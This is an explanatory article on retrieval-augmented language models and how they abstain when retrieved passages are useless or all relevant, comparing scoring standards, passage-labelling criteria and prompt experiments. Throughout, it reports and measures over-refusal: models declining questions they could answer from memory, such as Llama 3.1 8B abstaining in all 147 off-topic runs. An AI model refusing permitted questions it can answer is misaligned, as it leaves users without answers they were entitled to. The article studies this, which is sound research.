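# How retrieval-augmented language models behave when every retrieved document is noise or every document is relevant

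## Retrieval, abstention and what counts as a correct refusal

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds documents, such as encyclopedia pages or a company's files, and adds their text to a language model's prompt alongside the question. Without retrieval, the model has only its *parametric knowledge*, which is whatever it can recall from its trained weights. That knowledge stops at some date and is patchy for obscure facts.

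Sometimes none of the retrieved documents helps answer the question, and sometimes all of them do. These two extremes are useful to study because they show how a model behaves without evidence and how it behaves when all it retrieves is evidence. When the documents are useless, the model might decline to answer, or it might answer from what it learned in training. Researchers disagree about which is right, so the same refusal can count as a success in one study and an error in another.

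### From question to response

A RAG system first searches a collection for the *k* passages that best match the question. The developer sets *k* beforehand, often to three, five or ten. A language model then reads those passages, which together make up the *context*, and writes a response.

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, describes a system small enough to run on a machine with 8 GB of memory. It turns the question *q* and each passage *d* into lists of 384 numbers, **e**<sub>q</sub> and **e**<sub>d</sub>, and scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between them:

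$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\mathbf{e}_q\cdot\mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert\mathbf{e}_q\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}_d\rVert}$$

The three passages with the highest scores go into the prompt, and nothing checks whether they answer the question. Because the search selects passages by rank, it fills its *k* places even when the best match is useless. For example, one of Fasolino's questions is how many escalators the Burj Khalifa has, and the model still gets three passages although none in the collection supports an answer.

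A search can also miss an answer that is in the collection. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) presents a benchmark built from a wiki about the video game Minecraft. For 9% of the questions answerable from the wiki, the five passages returned by the search did not include the question's source passage.

### One question under three conditions

Even an everyday question can retrieve only irrelevant passages, as Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) found in *Knowing When You Don't Know* while building NoMIRACL, a dataset of questions in 18 languages. Native speakers wrote questions after reading a snippet of Wikipedia, a search system fetched up to ten passages for each question, and annotators judged every passage for relevance. For the question "What does the AC button on a calculator stand for?", the search found Wikipedia's article on calculators, which had nothing about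 the AC button, and none of the other passages helped either. NoMIRACL contains almost 25,000 questions with no relevant passage.

The answer is "all clear". A researcher can put the question to a model under three conditions:

- **Closed-book.** The model gets the question and no documents. It can answer only if it remembers what AC means.
- **All-noise context.** The model gets the question with passages that don't help, such as the ones that NoMIRACL's search returned.
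- **All-relevant context.** The model gets the question with passages that all help. Imagine ten extracts from calculator manuals, each explaining that AC means "all clear".

Most real contexts fall between the last two. The closed-book run is the baseline because it shows what the model can do without retrieval.

Whether a passage is "noise" depends on the criterion researchers use to label it, and criteria vary. Two common kinds of passage are *gold passages*, which a dataset marks as containing the answer, and *hard negatives*, which the search ranks highly although they lack the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is on topic, but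 only a passage that names CERN answers the question.

### What an abstention is

A model *abstains* when it declines to answer because knowledge is missing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, uses the word more broadly, for any refusal to answer. It includes refusals for safety reasons, which are a separate matter, and partial abstentions, in which a model says it can't answer but guesses anyway.

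Abstentions are hard to count because some responses are borderline. Fasolino's program searches each response for phrases such as "not enough information" or "unclear". DECLINECRAFT uses a second language model as a judge, partly to catch responses that only look like abstentions. When asked about copper horse armor, which Minecraft added after DECLINECRAFT's copy of the wiki ends, one model replied that no such item existed and that it would therefore give zero points of protection. The true figure is four. DECLINECRAFT does not count this response as an abstention because the model had no grounds for denying that the item existed.

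Wen and colleagues' reasons to abstain include an irrelevant or insufficient context and a model's low confidence in its answer. In their formal definition, a system abstains fully if it scores zero on either count. Read literally, this means that a model should refuse when the context is useless, even if it is sure of the answer. Researchers would disagree about whether that is right.

### Two standards for a correct refusal

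Under a *documents-only* standard, the model may use only its context, so abstaining is always right when every document is noise. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) uses this standard. It counts a question as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one of the claims in the reference answer. For any other question, the correct response is a refusal, and an answer counts as a hallucination even when it is true. By this definition, a model that reads the calculator article and replies "all clear" has hallucinated.

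Song and colleagues give no credit for recalled facts because they want every claim to rest on a document that the reader can look up, and they want to score the model separately from the search system. If recalled facts earned credit, a model that ignored its documents could outscore one that used them faithfully. They concede in a footnote that models are expected to use their parametric knowledge in many applications. Recalled facts matter even less in NoMIRACL's test, where the model only has to judge whether any of the passages answers the question, so knowing what AC stands for doesn't help.

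Under a *documents-plus-memory* standard, the model may use everything it has, and abstaining is wrong if it knows the answer. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, put this formally. Let KB<sub>param</sub> be the set of questions that the model answers correctly with no documents, and KB<sub>r</sub> the set of questions whose retrieved passages contain the answer. The questions that the whole system ought to answer are the union of the two:

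$$KB_{\mathrm{rag}}=KB_{\mathrm{param}}\cup KB_{r}$$

Questions fall into four groups, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the retrieved passages contain it. Abstention is correct only when neither is true. Sun and colleagues sample several closed-book answers and count the model as knowing the answer if the share of correct ones passes a threshold.

The standards give different verdicts on only one of those groups, the questions that the model can answer but whose passages don't contain the answer. Sun and colleagues measured this group for several of Meta's Llama models, and its size varied widely. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, 4,630 questions had passages without the answer, and Llama 2 13B could answer 1,978 of them, or 43%, from memory. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the smaller Llama 2 7B could answer 40 of 1,281 such questions,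 or 3%. If a model refused whenever the passages lacked the answer, the choice of standard would change the verdict on nearly half of its refusals in the first case but very few in the second.

The two teams' refusal wordings show why the same response can pass by one standard and fail by another. Song and colleagues' model apologizes that it "couldn't find an answer to your question in the search results". Sun and colleagues' model replies that the question is "beyond the scope of my knowledge and the references". If a model knows what AC stands for but is given only the calculator article, the first reply is true, but the second is false because the answer is within the model's knowledge. A bare "I don't know" could mean either, so the scorer has to choose an interpretation.

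Fasolino's control runs show how sharply the two standards can conflict. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 83.7% of 147 closed-book runs, on questions mostly about famous people and places. Fasolino then gave it three true but off-topic passages and a *context-only instruction*, a prompt telling it to answer only from the supplied documents and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". It abstained in all 147 runs, which is a perfect score by the documents-only standard, but by the documents-plus-memory standard it failed to give correct answers it could have given in more than four fifths of the runs. The test covered only 37 distinct questions and one model, and the closed-book runs had to use a different prompt, but no plausible correction for these limits would close so large a gap.

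This is hardly the model's fault, since it followed the prompt. DECLINECRAFT found a milder version of the same behaviour in nine model set-ups that were given a context-only instruction and a single retrieved passage. They declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. When the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions. The retrieved passage was the right one for 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that obeyed the context-only instruction had to refuse many of the others even if it knew the answers.

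The sensible standard therefore depends on what the operator wants. If the operator requires a source for every answer, the documents-only standard is the fair test of the model, and any lost answers result from the operator's policy. Without such a rule, a model that could correctly explain what AC means but declines to answer has failed.

One complication is that a model's memorized facts go out of date. Rashtchian and Juan mention a question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer became nine when sesame joined the list in 2023, so a model with older training data would probably answer eight with confidence. A researcher with an answer key can see that the model lacks the current answer, but its user can't.

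### Six outcomes and two rates

Scoring by the documents-plus-memory standard requires knowing whether the model should have answered and what it did. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, hold that a model should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong. They distinguish four outcomes: the model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, abstains when its answer would have been right, or abstains when its answer would have been wrong.

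Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, extend this to six. They first sort the questions into "should answer" and "should refuse" using repeated closed-book answers, and then record what the model does under the condition they are testing:

| | Correct answer | Refusal | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | A | B | C |
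| **Should refuse** | D | E | F |

Cells C and D contain the cases where a model gets a question wrong when it should know the answer, or right when it shouldn't. These cases can occur because the label and the response come from separate runs. A model may miss a question it usually gets right, especially when the prompt changes, and it sometimes correctly answers one it usually gets wrong.

Two rates summarize the refusals:

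$$\text{over-refusal}=\frac{B}{A+B+C}\qquad\qquad\text{proper refusal}=\frac{E}{D+E+F}$$

Over-refusal is the share of should-answer questions that the model refuses, so lower is better. Proper refusal is the share of should-refuse questions that it refuses, so higher is better.

Here is an example with 100 invented questions and invented results. Closed-book, a model reliably answers 60 of them and fails on the other 40. A researcher then asks all 100 again with an all-noise context:

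| Invented data | Correct answer | Refusal | Incorrect answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Should answer** | A = 33 | B = 21 | C = 6 | 60 |
| **Should refuse** | D = 2 | E = 28 | F = 10 | 40 |

The over-refusal rate is 21/60, or 35%, and the proper refusal rate is 28/40, or 70%. If the AC question is among the 21 in cell B, the model could have answered that AC means "all clear" but refused when given documents about calculators.

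Under the documents-only standard, all 100 questions belong in the "should refuse" row because no context contains an answer. That row now holds the same 100 responses: 35 correct answers, 49 refusals and 16 incorrect answers. Proper refusal drops to 49%, and over-refusal is undefined because its denominator is zero. The 21 refusals previously scored as mistakes now count as successes, and the 33 correct answers from memory now count as failures, so the change of standard alone reverses the verdict on 54 responses.

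Neither the proper-refusal rate nor the over-refusal rate is very informative alone. A model that refuses everything gets 100% for proper refusal, and only its over-refusal rate, also 100%, shows that it refuses questions it should answer. Fasolino's off-topic runs score 100% on both rates if the closed-book results serve as labels.

The labels also need care when every document is relevant. If the documents supply the answers, all 100 questions belong in the "should answer" row under either standard, and every refusal is an over-refusal. If the researcher keeps the closed-book labels instead, 40 questions stay in the "should refuse" row, and each correct answer the model takes from a gold passage counts in cell D and lowers the proper-refusal rate. Zhou and colleagues keep their closed-book labels here so that their conditions stay comparable, and they caution readers about interpreting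 the resulting refusal scores.

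## Criteria for labelling documents as signal or noise

To build an all-noise context, researchers must first decide which passages are noise. They can use the dataset's labels, search for the answer string, check whether a passage supports the answer, judge its topic, judge the whole set of passages together, or test how the passage affects a model's output. These criteria need different inputs and often produce different labels.

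Suppose the question is "In which country was the architect of the Sydney Opera House born?", the answer key says "Denmark", and a search returns three passages:

- **Passage A:** Jørn Utzon won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House in 1957.
- **Passage B:** Jørn Utzon was born in Copenhagen in April 1918.
- **Passage C:** Copenhagen, the Danish capital, lies mostly on the island of Zealand.

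Together the passages answer the question. None does so alone, and the word "Denmark" appears in none of them.

### Gold marks

The researcher doesn't have to add gold marks, because whoever built the dataset has already recorded where each answer comes from. Gold marks suit *multi-hop* questions, which require combining facts from several places. HotpotQA, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia, lists the supporting facts for each question, and a dataset built that way would mark passages A, B and C as gold.

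Dataset builders can't mark passages as relevant if they never looked at them, so a search through a large collection may return unmarked passages that answer the question. Marked passages can also lack the information needed to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, used a language model to judge whether contexts held enough information. FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, supplies hand-picked web pages that should support each answer, yet the model found enough information in only 77.4% of the contexts. The researchers had cut each context to 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference.

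MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset, supplies 20 snippets with each question, and the judge found 55.4% of these contexts insufficient. This figure is harder to interpret because all the questions came from the subset that MuSiQue's builders class as answerable. For many of them, either the builders or the judge must be wrong, and a judge can easily miss a connection that runs through four snippets.

### Answer strings and entailment

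The test that takes the least work is to have a program search the passage for the answer key's wording. This test would label passages A, B and C as noise, but a report that the Queen of Denmark had toured the Opera House as signal. It is even less reliable for answers such as "yes" or "four", which appear in passages on all sorts of subjects.

Joren and colleagues give examples of such mistakes from scoring models' responses, and the same mistakes would occur with passages. String matching rejected "August 13, 1896" because the key had the day first, and "Jerry Buss" because the key had "Gerald Hatten Buss". For a question about which premiere on Amazon's video service had drawn the most viewers, the key was the title of the series, and string matching accepted a plot summary that mentioned the Rings of Power.

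*Entailment* is a stricter criterion. The researcher gives a model the question, the known answer and the passage, and the model classifies whether the passage supports that answer. A good entailment model accepts paraphrases and rejects passages that mention the answer only by accident. But any fault in the answer key carries over to the labels. If two people share a name, and the key is about one of them while the passage describes the other, an informative passage is labelled as noise.

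A system in use doesn't have the correct answer, but it can check the answer it is about to give against the retrieved documents. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) labels the evidence as supporting the proposed answer, refuting it, or being insufficient to justify it. The label therefore depends on the proposed answer as well as the documents. For example, passages A, B and C support "Denmark" and refute "Sweden".

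### Topical relevance

People and models can also judge relevance from the question and the passage, without a reference answer. But "relevant" can mean either that the passage is on the question's topic or that it helps answer the question. NoMIRACL's annotators used the second meaning, so they rejected the calculator article.

*MATRI* (2026), which describes a maternal health assistant, separates the two meanings by having a language model label each passage as direct (it contains the answer), related (on topic but insufficient) or irrelevant. This is clearly better than a single "relevant" label, but the model still labels passages one at a time, although the benchmark's questions are supposed to need evidence from several. A passage that supplies a necessary step but not the answer could be labelled only as related. Passage C would probably be labelled irrelevant, because the question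 alone gives no reason to think that Copenhagen matters.

### The definition of sufficient context

Joren and colleagues avoid these problems by labelling the context as a whole. Let *Q* be the question, *C* the context and *A′* any possible answer. Their definition of *sufficient context* is:

$$\mathrm{Sufficient}(Q,C)\iff \exists A':\ \mathrm{Plausible}(A'\mid Q,C)$$

The context is sufficient if it yields at least one plausible answer *A′*. An answer is plausible if it could be an answer to the question. For example, a plausible answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a location.

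Entailment tests whether the context supports an answer *A* that is fixed in advance. A context that entails *A* is sufficient, because a plausible answer exists. But a sufficient context may not entail *A*, because it may support an answer other than the one in the key. A sufficiency judge therefore needs no answer key, so a system can use it on live questions.

Under this criterion, a false document can make a context sufficient. For the question about food allergens on American labels, an old page that lists eight would be enough, although that answer is out of date. Joren and colleagues accept this drawback deliberately, partly because answer keys also contain errors. Their prompt for the judge does include the date of the question, which may help the judge identify outdated pages.

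They add three remarks on difficult cases.

For multi-hop questions, the judge may combine facts but may not invent links between them. For example, a context that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. If the context also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it establishes that Bob was born there.

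When a question is ambiguous, the context is sufficient only if it separates the possible readings and answers the question under each. For example, a context for "What sport does Mia play?" is sufficient if it says that Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball. A careful response would give both answers or ask which Mia the user means.

If the context permits several answers, it must also contain enough information to choose between them. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille would make it clear that the country is France.

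The definition depends partly on its remarks. "France" is a country and fits "Ali lives in Paris", so that context might pass under the formula alone, and only the remark on ambiguous contexts rules it out. The train example also relies on the fact that trains don't run from Texas to France, which no document states. The definition must therefore allow some common knowledge, but it doesn't say how much. For the Opera House question, a lenient judge would find passages A and B sufficient because Copenhagen's location is common knowledge, while a strict judge would require passage C.

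### Testing automatic labels on 115 cases

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 question-context pairs by hand, without looking at the answer keys, to test whether a model could apply the definition. They drew the pairs from four public datasets and deliberately made them difficult, for instance by including contexts that mention a name from the question but don't answer it.

The best judge was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in a version from May 2024. It was instructed to break the question into steps, including any hidden assumptions and arithmetic, answer each step from the context, and then give a verdict of 1 or 0. The prompt includes one solved example, a question about the year in which the publisher of a railway safety booklet by Roald Dahl ceased to exist. The context is sufficient because it names the British Railways Board as the publisher and elsewhere includes the fact that the board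 operated until 2001.

The table compares this judge with the alternatives. FLAMe is a smaller Google model from 2024 trained to evaluate text, and TRUE-NLI is an entailment model from 2022. Precision is the share of "sufficient" verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of truly sufficient contexts that the method found.

| Method | Needs the answer key? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
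|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one example | No | 93.0% | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| FLAMe | No | 87.8% | 0.853 | 0.935 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no example | No | 87.0% | 0.885 | 0.871 |
| TRUE-NLI (entailment) | Yes | 82.6% | 0.938 | 0.726 |
| Answer-string match | Yes | 80.9% | 0.870 | 0.758 |

These rates imply that 62 of the contexts were sufficient and 53 were not. Gemini with an example wrongly accepted four insufficient contexts and missed four sufficient ones. Entailment wrongly accepted only three but missed 17, as expected for a test that recognizes a single answer. String matching wrongly accepted seven and missed 15. The comparison favours entailment, because the researchers chose its cut-off score to perform best on these same 115 cases.

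The 93.0% is encouraging, but it comes from only 115 cases, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. It also may not hold for other judges and datasets. *S2G-RAG* (2026) reports that its own judge, tested on HotpotQA, wrongly passed 6.44% of insufficient contexts and wrongly rejected 31.60% of sufficient ones. An experimenter who labelled that judge's rejects "contexts without an answer" would include many that have one.

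### Why sufficiency belongs to the set

Passages A, B and C show how documents that look useless separately can answer a question together. Relevant documents can also provide insufficient context. For example, ten accounts of how the Opera House was built are all relevant to it, but they can't answer a question about where its architect was born if none mentions the birthplace.

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) revealed the passages for multi-hop questions one at a time and found that models almost never succeeded until the last necessary passage appeared. On questions that require a chain of three facts, the success rate was 0.06 with the first two facts, although the untrained model's confidence had already reached 0.71.

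Qiu and colleagues explain why the two obvious ways of combining separate passage scores, taking the highest and averaging, both fail. If the highest score is used, one passage that seems to support the answer can determine the verdict even when a necessary step is missing. If the scores are averaged and one passage out of ten flatly contradicts the proposed answer while the other nine are neutral, the contradiction barely affects the average.

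Researchers compared methods on 4,026 cases built from HotpotQA, scoring each by macro-F1, which averages performance over the three labels and has a maximum of 1. Averaging passage scores reached 0.65, while a model that read all the passages joined together reached 0.89. The researchers' own method reached 0.91. It also starts from separate passage scores, but it tracks which claims have support and whether passages conflict. Scoring passages separately can therefore work if the combining step preserves information about what is missing or disputed.

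A method designed to judge a set of passages together can still end up judging parts of it separately. FLAMe can't read long texts, so Joren and colleagues split each context into 1,600-token chunks and labelled the context sufficient if any chunk was. If passages A, B and C fell into three different chunks, FLAMe would probably reject a sufficient context.

Adding a document can also make a sufficient context insufficient. If a fourth passage said that Utzon was born in Stockholm, and nothing showed which passage was right, the context would no longer determine the answer. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about products, requires models to abstain in such cases. This applies only if the conflict concerns the fact in question, so a disagreement about the year of the competition wouldn't matter.

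Because labelling whole sets by hand is slow, researchers often make insufficient sets by damaging sufficient ones. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes three ways to do this: replace a necessary passage with a distractor, delete it, or keep the passages and swap in a related question that they can't answer. Each method can leave clues to the label. Deletion makes the set smaller, so a judge could learn to count passages instead of reading them. Word overlap can be another clue. When Qiu and colleagues adapted SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, a baseline that used only word overlap scored 1.4 times as high as their trained verifier, so they kept SciFact only as a warning and built their main test from HotpotQA.

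### Usefulness to a particular model

A researcher can label documents by whether a model answers correctly when given them, rather than by judging the text. This measures what an operator cares about, but the label then depends on the model as well as the documents.

*TRIO* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels contexts by whether a model answers correctly when given them, and uses the labels to train a judge. The model answers the same question with the same context 16 times. The context is "sufficient" if all 16 answers are correct, "insufficient" if all 16 are wrong, and unlabelled otherwise. If the model has a chance *p* of answering correctly each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a "sufficient" label is *p*<sup>16</sup>. For a model that is right nine times out of ten, that is only about 19%. A somewhat better model could therefore change the same context from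 unlabelled to sufficient.

The rule also doesn't identify the source of a correct answer. A model that has memorized Utzon's birthplace will answer correctly 16 times with any context, including one about calculators. Guessing can also produce false signal labels. One of Joren and colleagues' example questions asks whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, and a model that always answers "yes" has an even chance of passing all 16 trials.

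One remedy is to count only the improvement over what the model could do before. Ren and colleagues do this when they train the part of their system that writes search queries. Its reward is

$$R=\mathrm{F1}(y_{n+1},y^{*})-\mathrm{F1}(y_n,y^{*})$$

where *y*\* is the correct answer, *y*<sub>n</sub> is the model's answer before the new documents arrive, *y*<sub>n+1</sub> is its answer afterwards, and F1 measures the overlap in words. Applied to labelling, this reverses the verdict for a model that already knows the answer. If usefulness means answering correctly *with* a document, every document is signal for that model. If it means answering *better* with the document than without it, every document is noise, even a biography of Utzon that states the answer outright.

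Finer measurements reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*CL-RAG*, 2025) discuss the probability that the model gives to the correct answer and the answer's rank among the outputs it considers. They note that the probability is unstable when documents vary a lot, and that the rank can't separate good documents from bad ones when the model already knows the answer, since the answer then comes first with nearly all of them. They therefore sort documents by the improvement in rank, use probability to break ties, and divide the sorted list into good documents, weaker ones and "hard negatives". The division depends on position in the list, so a passage that contains the answer can become a hard negative just because other passages helped more.

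### The three passages under every criterion

The labels for passages A, B and C now look like this:

| Criterion | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C | Whole context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mark in a multi-hop dataset | Signal | Signal | Signal | All-relevant |
| Contains the string "Denmark" | Noise | Noise | Noise | All-noise |
| Entails "Denmark" on its own | Noise | Noise | Noise | All-noise |
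| On the question's topic | Signal | Depends on the judge | Noise | Mixed |
| Sufficient context | No label | No label | No label | Sufficient |
| Useful alone to a model that knows none of these facts | Noise | Noise | Noise | All-noise |
| Useful alone to a model that knows the answer | Signal | Signal | Signal | All-relevant |

If a model read these passages and answered "Denmark", a researcher using string matching would record a correct answer from an all-noise context. The researcher might then credit the model's memory, or fault the model for ignoring an instruction to use only the documents, when it had worked out the answer from them. With gold marks, the researcher would record a correct answer from a context that contained relevant passages.

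A context can also be sufficient without being all-relevant, since one good passage among nine useless ones may be enough, and it can be insufficient without being all-noise, since it may lack only the last step. *EviBench* partly handles this by separating the smallest set of sources that establishes the answer from the larger set that a response may properly cite. With passages A, B and C, the smallest set is all three, on a strict reading. With ten calculator manuals that each explain the AC button, any one is enough and the other nine are still acceptable citations.

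### Degrees and parts

A binary label can group very different contexts together. Qiu and colleagues build three kinds of insufficient context: one lacks a necessary fact but keeps others, one is closely related but never makes the required connection, and one contains only distractors. All three get the same label, although the first still contains passages that the dataset marks as gold.

Joren and colleagues suggest a numerical score as future work, and other researchers have since tried finer scales. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (Zhang and Wu, 2026), which grades evidence on five levels. One level covers partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. Passages A and B without C might belong there, whereas a yes-or-no label would force a choice between the strict and the lenient reading. The five categories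 in *EviBench* instead record whether sources are missing, whether the remaining ones still suffice, and whether any sources conflict. A missing source is no reason to abstain if the others answer the question.

None of these scales helps when someone asks several things at once, so Mohammadi labels each part of a three-part question separately. In one scenario, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for admission, what English test score is required and whether an average of 70% is high enough. The reference material might cover one, two or all three parts. Mohammadi wrote five such scenarios with six versions of the material each, for a total of 30 cases with 50 covered and 40 uncovered parts.

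If each question had only one label, only the five with complete material would be labelled sufficient. The other 25 would be labelled insufficient, even though they contain 35 of the 50 covered parts. A model that refused all 25 would get a perfect score on an abstention test while withholding 35 answers that its documents supported.

Finer labels are harder to apply consistently, at least when labelling responses. Mohammadi hand-labelled 30 response parts without seeing a judge model's verdicts, and the labels matched on 28. After Mohammadi added a verdict for answers that are right but include an unsupported extra claim, the labels matched on only 18 of 30 parts in a new sample. Of the 12 disagreements, five were Mohammadi's mistakes, three were clear misses by the judge model, and four were borderline.

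## When every document is noise: the effect of the instruction

Whether a model abstains when its documents are useless depends heavily on the prompt, as Mohammadi's 30 cases show. With a default prompt that only described the model as an advisory assistant and introduced the reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added a short instruction to use only the context and to say when the material didn't cover something, the rates fell to 0% and 6%.

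Without the instruction, Haiku's rate of unsupported claims varied by subject, from 40% for questions about a visa holder's family to 97% for questions about automating job applications. With the instruction, the rate was zero in all five scenarios. A stricter judge model flagged more unsupported claims in the same responses, but the rate still fell by about as much, from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

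Each of these contexts covered at least one part of the user's question, so none was entirely noise. A cleaner test includes no useful passages.

### Three prompts on the same questions

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, built a test called GRAB-RAG from 1,000 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA. Each question appears with four different sets of five passages: gold passages only, a mixture of gold passages and hard negatives, hard negatives only, and four hard negatives plus a gold passage edited to support a wrong answer. Because the question stays the same, Setiawan can attribute any change in abstention to the passages.

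The all-noise context consists of the five hard negatives. These are the passages that the search ranked highest after Setiawan excluded those marked as gold and those in which a string match found the answer or a listed variant of it.

Setiawan tested three small models: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered under three prompts:

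- **Basic:** answer using only the provided context.
- **Abstention:** the same, but abstain if the context doesn't contain enough information.
- **Reasoning:** analyse whether the context is sufficient, then decide whether to answer.

The table shows the share of questions that each model answered when every document was noise. It covers the 202 questions from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA for which Setiawan could also construct a misleading passage.

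| Model and dataset | Basic | Abstention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 3.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the abstention prompt, no model answered more than 1% of the questions. The extra sentence made a large difference only for Phi on Natural Questions, where the number of answers fell from 54 to 2. Llama and Qwen rarely answered even under the basic prompt.

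That prompt is far from neutral, though. It restricts the model to its context, and the required response format made the model choose "answer" or "abstain" before writing anything else, even without an abstention rule. Mohammadi's default prompt had neither the restriction nor this required choice, which may be why its models filled most gaps. The format also weakens the test of reasoning, because the reasoning field comes last, after the model has made its decision.

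The selected questions slightly understate how often the models answer. On all 500 questions from Natural Questions, Llama answered 5.0% with the basic prompt and 1.4% with the abstention prompt. This implies that it answered about 6% of the excluded questions with the basic prompt, twice its rate on the selected ones.

GRAB-RAG uses the documents-only standard. The results look worse under the documents-plus-memory standard. Llama correctly answered about 66 of the 202 selected questions (32.7%) closed-book, but it answered none when given the abstention prompt and five useless passages. The near-perfect abstention also depended on the passages looking useless, since the models answered far more often when given a fluent passage that supported a wrong answer.

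### A strict instruction and unused knowledge

Fasolino's control runs show the same loss on easier questions. Llama 3.1 8B could answer most of them on its own, but it always abstained when given off-topic passages and instructed to answer only from the context.

Under the instruction, the model still answered most questions when Fasolino gave it the passages that the search had retrieved. In this separate set of 147 runs, it answered 77.6% correctly and abstained in 12.2%. It gave no correct answer to eight questions that it had answered correctly without documents, and in all eight the search had missed the relevant passage. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model replied "San Francisco 49ers" without documents but "Not enough information" with the retrieved passages.

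Even if Fasolino's 37 distinct questions were a random sample, a model that abstained on all of them might still answer up to about 8% of such questions.

A more serious limitation is that the closed-book prompt told the model to use its own knowledge, so when Fasolino added passages, it also withdrew permission to use memory. Separating the two effects would require a run with off-topic passages and permission to use memory. The closest evidence comes from the Minecraft benchmark DECLINECRAFT, where models declined far fewer answerable questions once the prompt allowed them to use what they knew. The instruction probably explains most of Fasolino's result too.

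Permission to answer from memory doesn't always restore the answers a model loses when it is given documents. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) reports a test of Qwen2.5 3B on 200 questions. The model got 12.0% right when told to answer from the retrieved passages, 12.5% (one more question) when told to use them only if they helped and otherwise rely on its own knowledge, and 19.5% with no passages. The passages were ordinary search results rather than all noise, and the test measured accuracy rather than abstention. Still, the results suggest that documents can prevent a small model from giving correct answers it would give without them, even when the prompt lets it answer from memory.

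### When the search tool reports a failure

Developers can also put a message where the documents would normally go. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this on search agents, models that write their own queries and can search again after reading the results. The agents could search an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages up to eight times per question.

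For 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, the researchers removed the articles that contained the gold passages and any other passage that included the answer string. The ordinary search tool then gave the agents only noise. The modified tool instead returned the message "No reliable results were found for this query", followed by a note that the index might lack the information.

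When every document was noise, the instruction raised the average abstention rate from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, continued to answer from memory.

The next table shows how abstention changed with the wording and placement of the message. Each figure is an average over the models and both datasets. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a developer gives the model before the user's question.

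| What the agent received | Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Useless passages | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| Useless passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 1.8% |
| Useless passages, and an abstention rule in the system prompt | 32.3% | 17.3% |
| An empty list of results | 79.4% | 2.8% (Sonnet only) |
| A bare "no result" code | 79.5% | 2.8% |
| The code with an explanation | 83.7% | 3.2% |
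| The code, the explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 5.9% |

For the first group, removing the passages mattered more than explaining why they were missing. An empty list produced almost as much abstention as the full explanation, while a warning placed above the passages added less than five percentage points. The passages evidently encouraged wrong answers, since 65% of the wrong answers under the ordinary tool copied words from one of them. However, an agent that sees an empty list no longer has an all-noise context. It is closer to the closed-book condition, except that it also has evidence that its search failed.

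Wording had a larger effect on Haiku than on the Qwen models. On Natural Questions, Haiku abstained on 34.2% of questions when the message included only the explanation and on 69.6% when it also included the advice. Qwen3 8B already abstained on 90.7% with the explanation alone, so the advice could improve that rate only slightly.

The contrast with GRAB-RAG is harder to explain. The standard system prompt already instructed these agents to answer "unknown" if they couldn't answer, but they usually answered anyway. Adding a rule that an agent without supporting evidence "must answer unknown rather than guess" raised abstention by only eight points in the first group. GRAB-RAG's abstention prompt has almost the same meaning, but models given it answered almost no questions.

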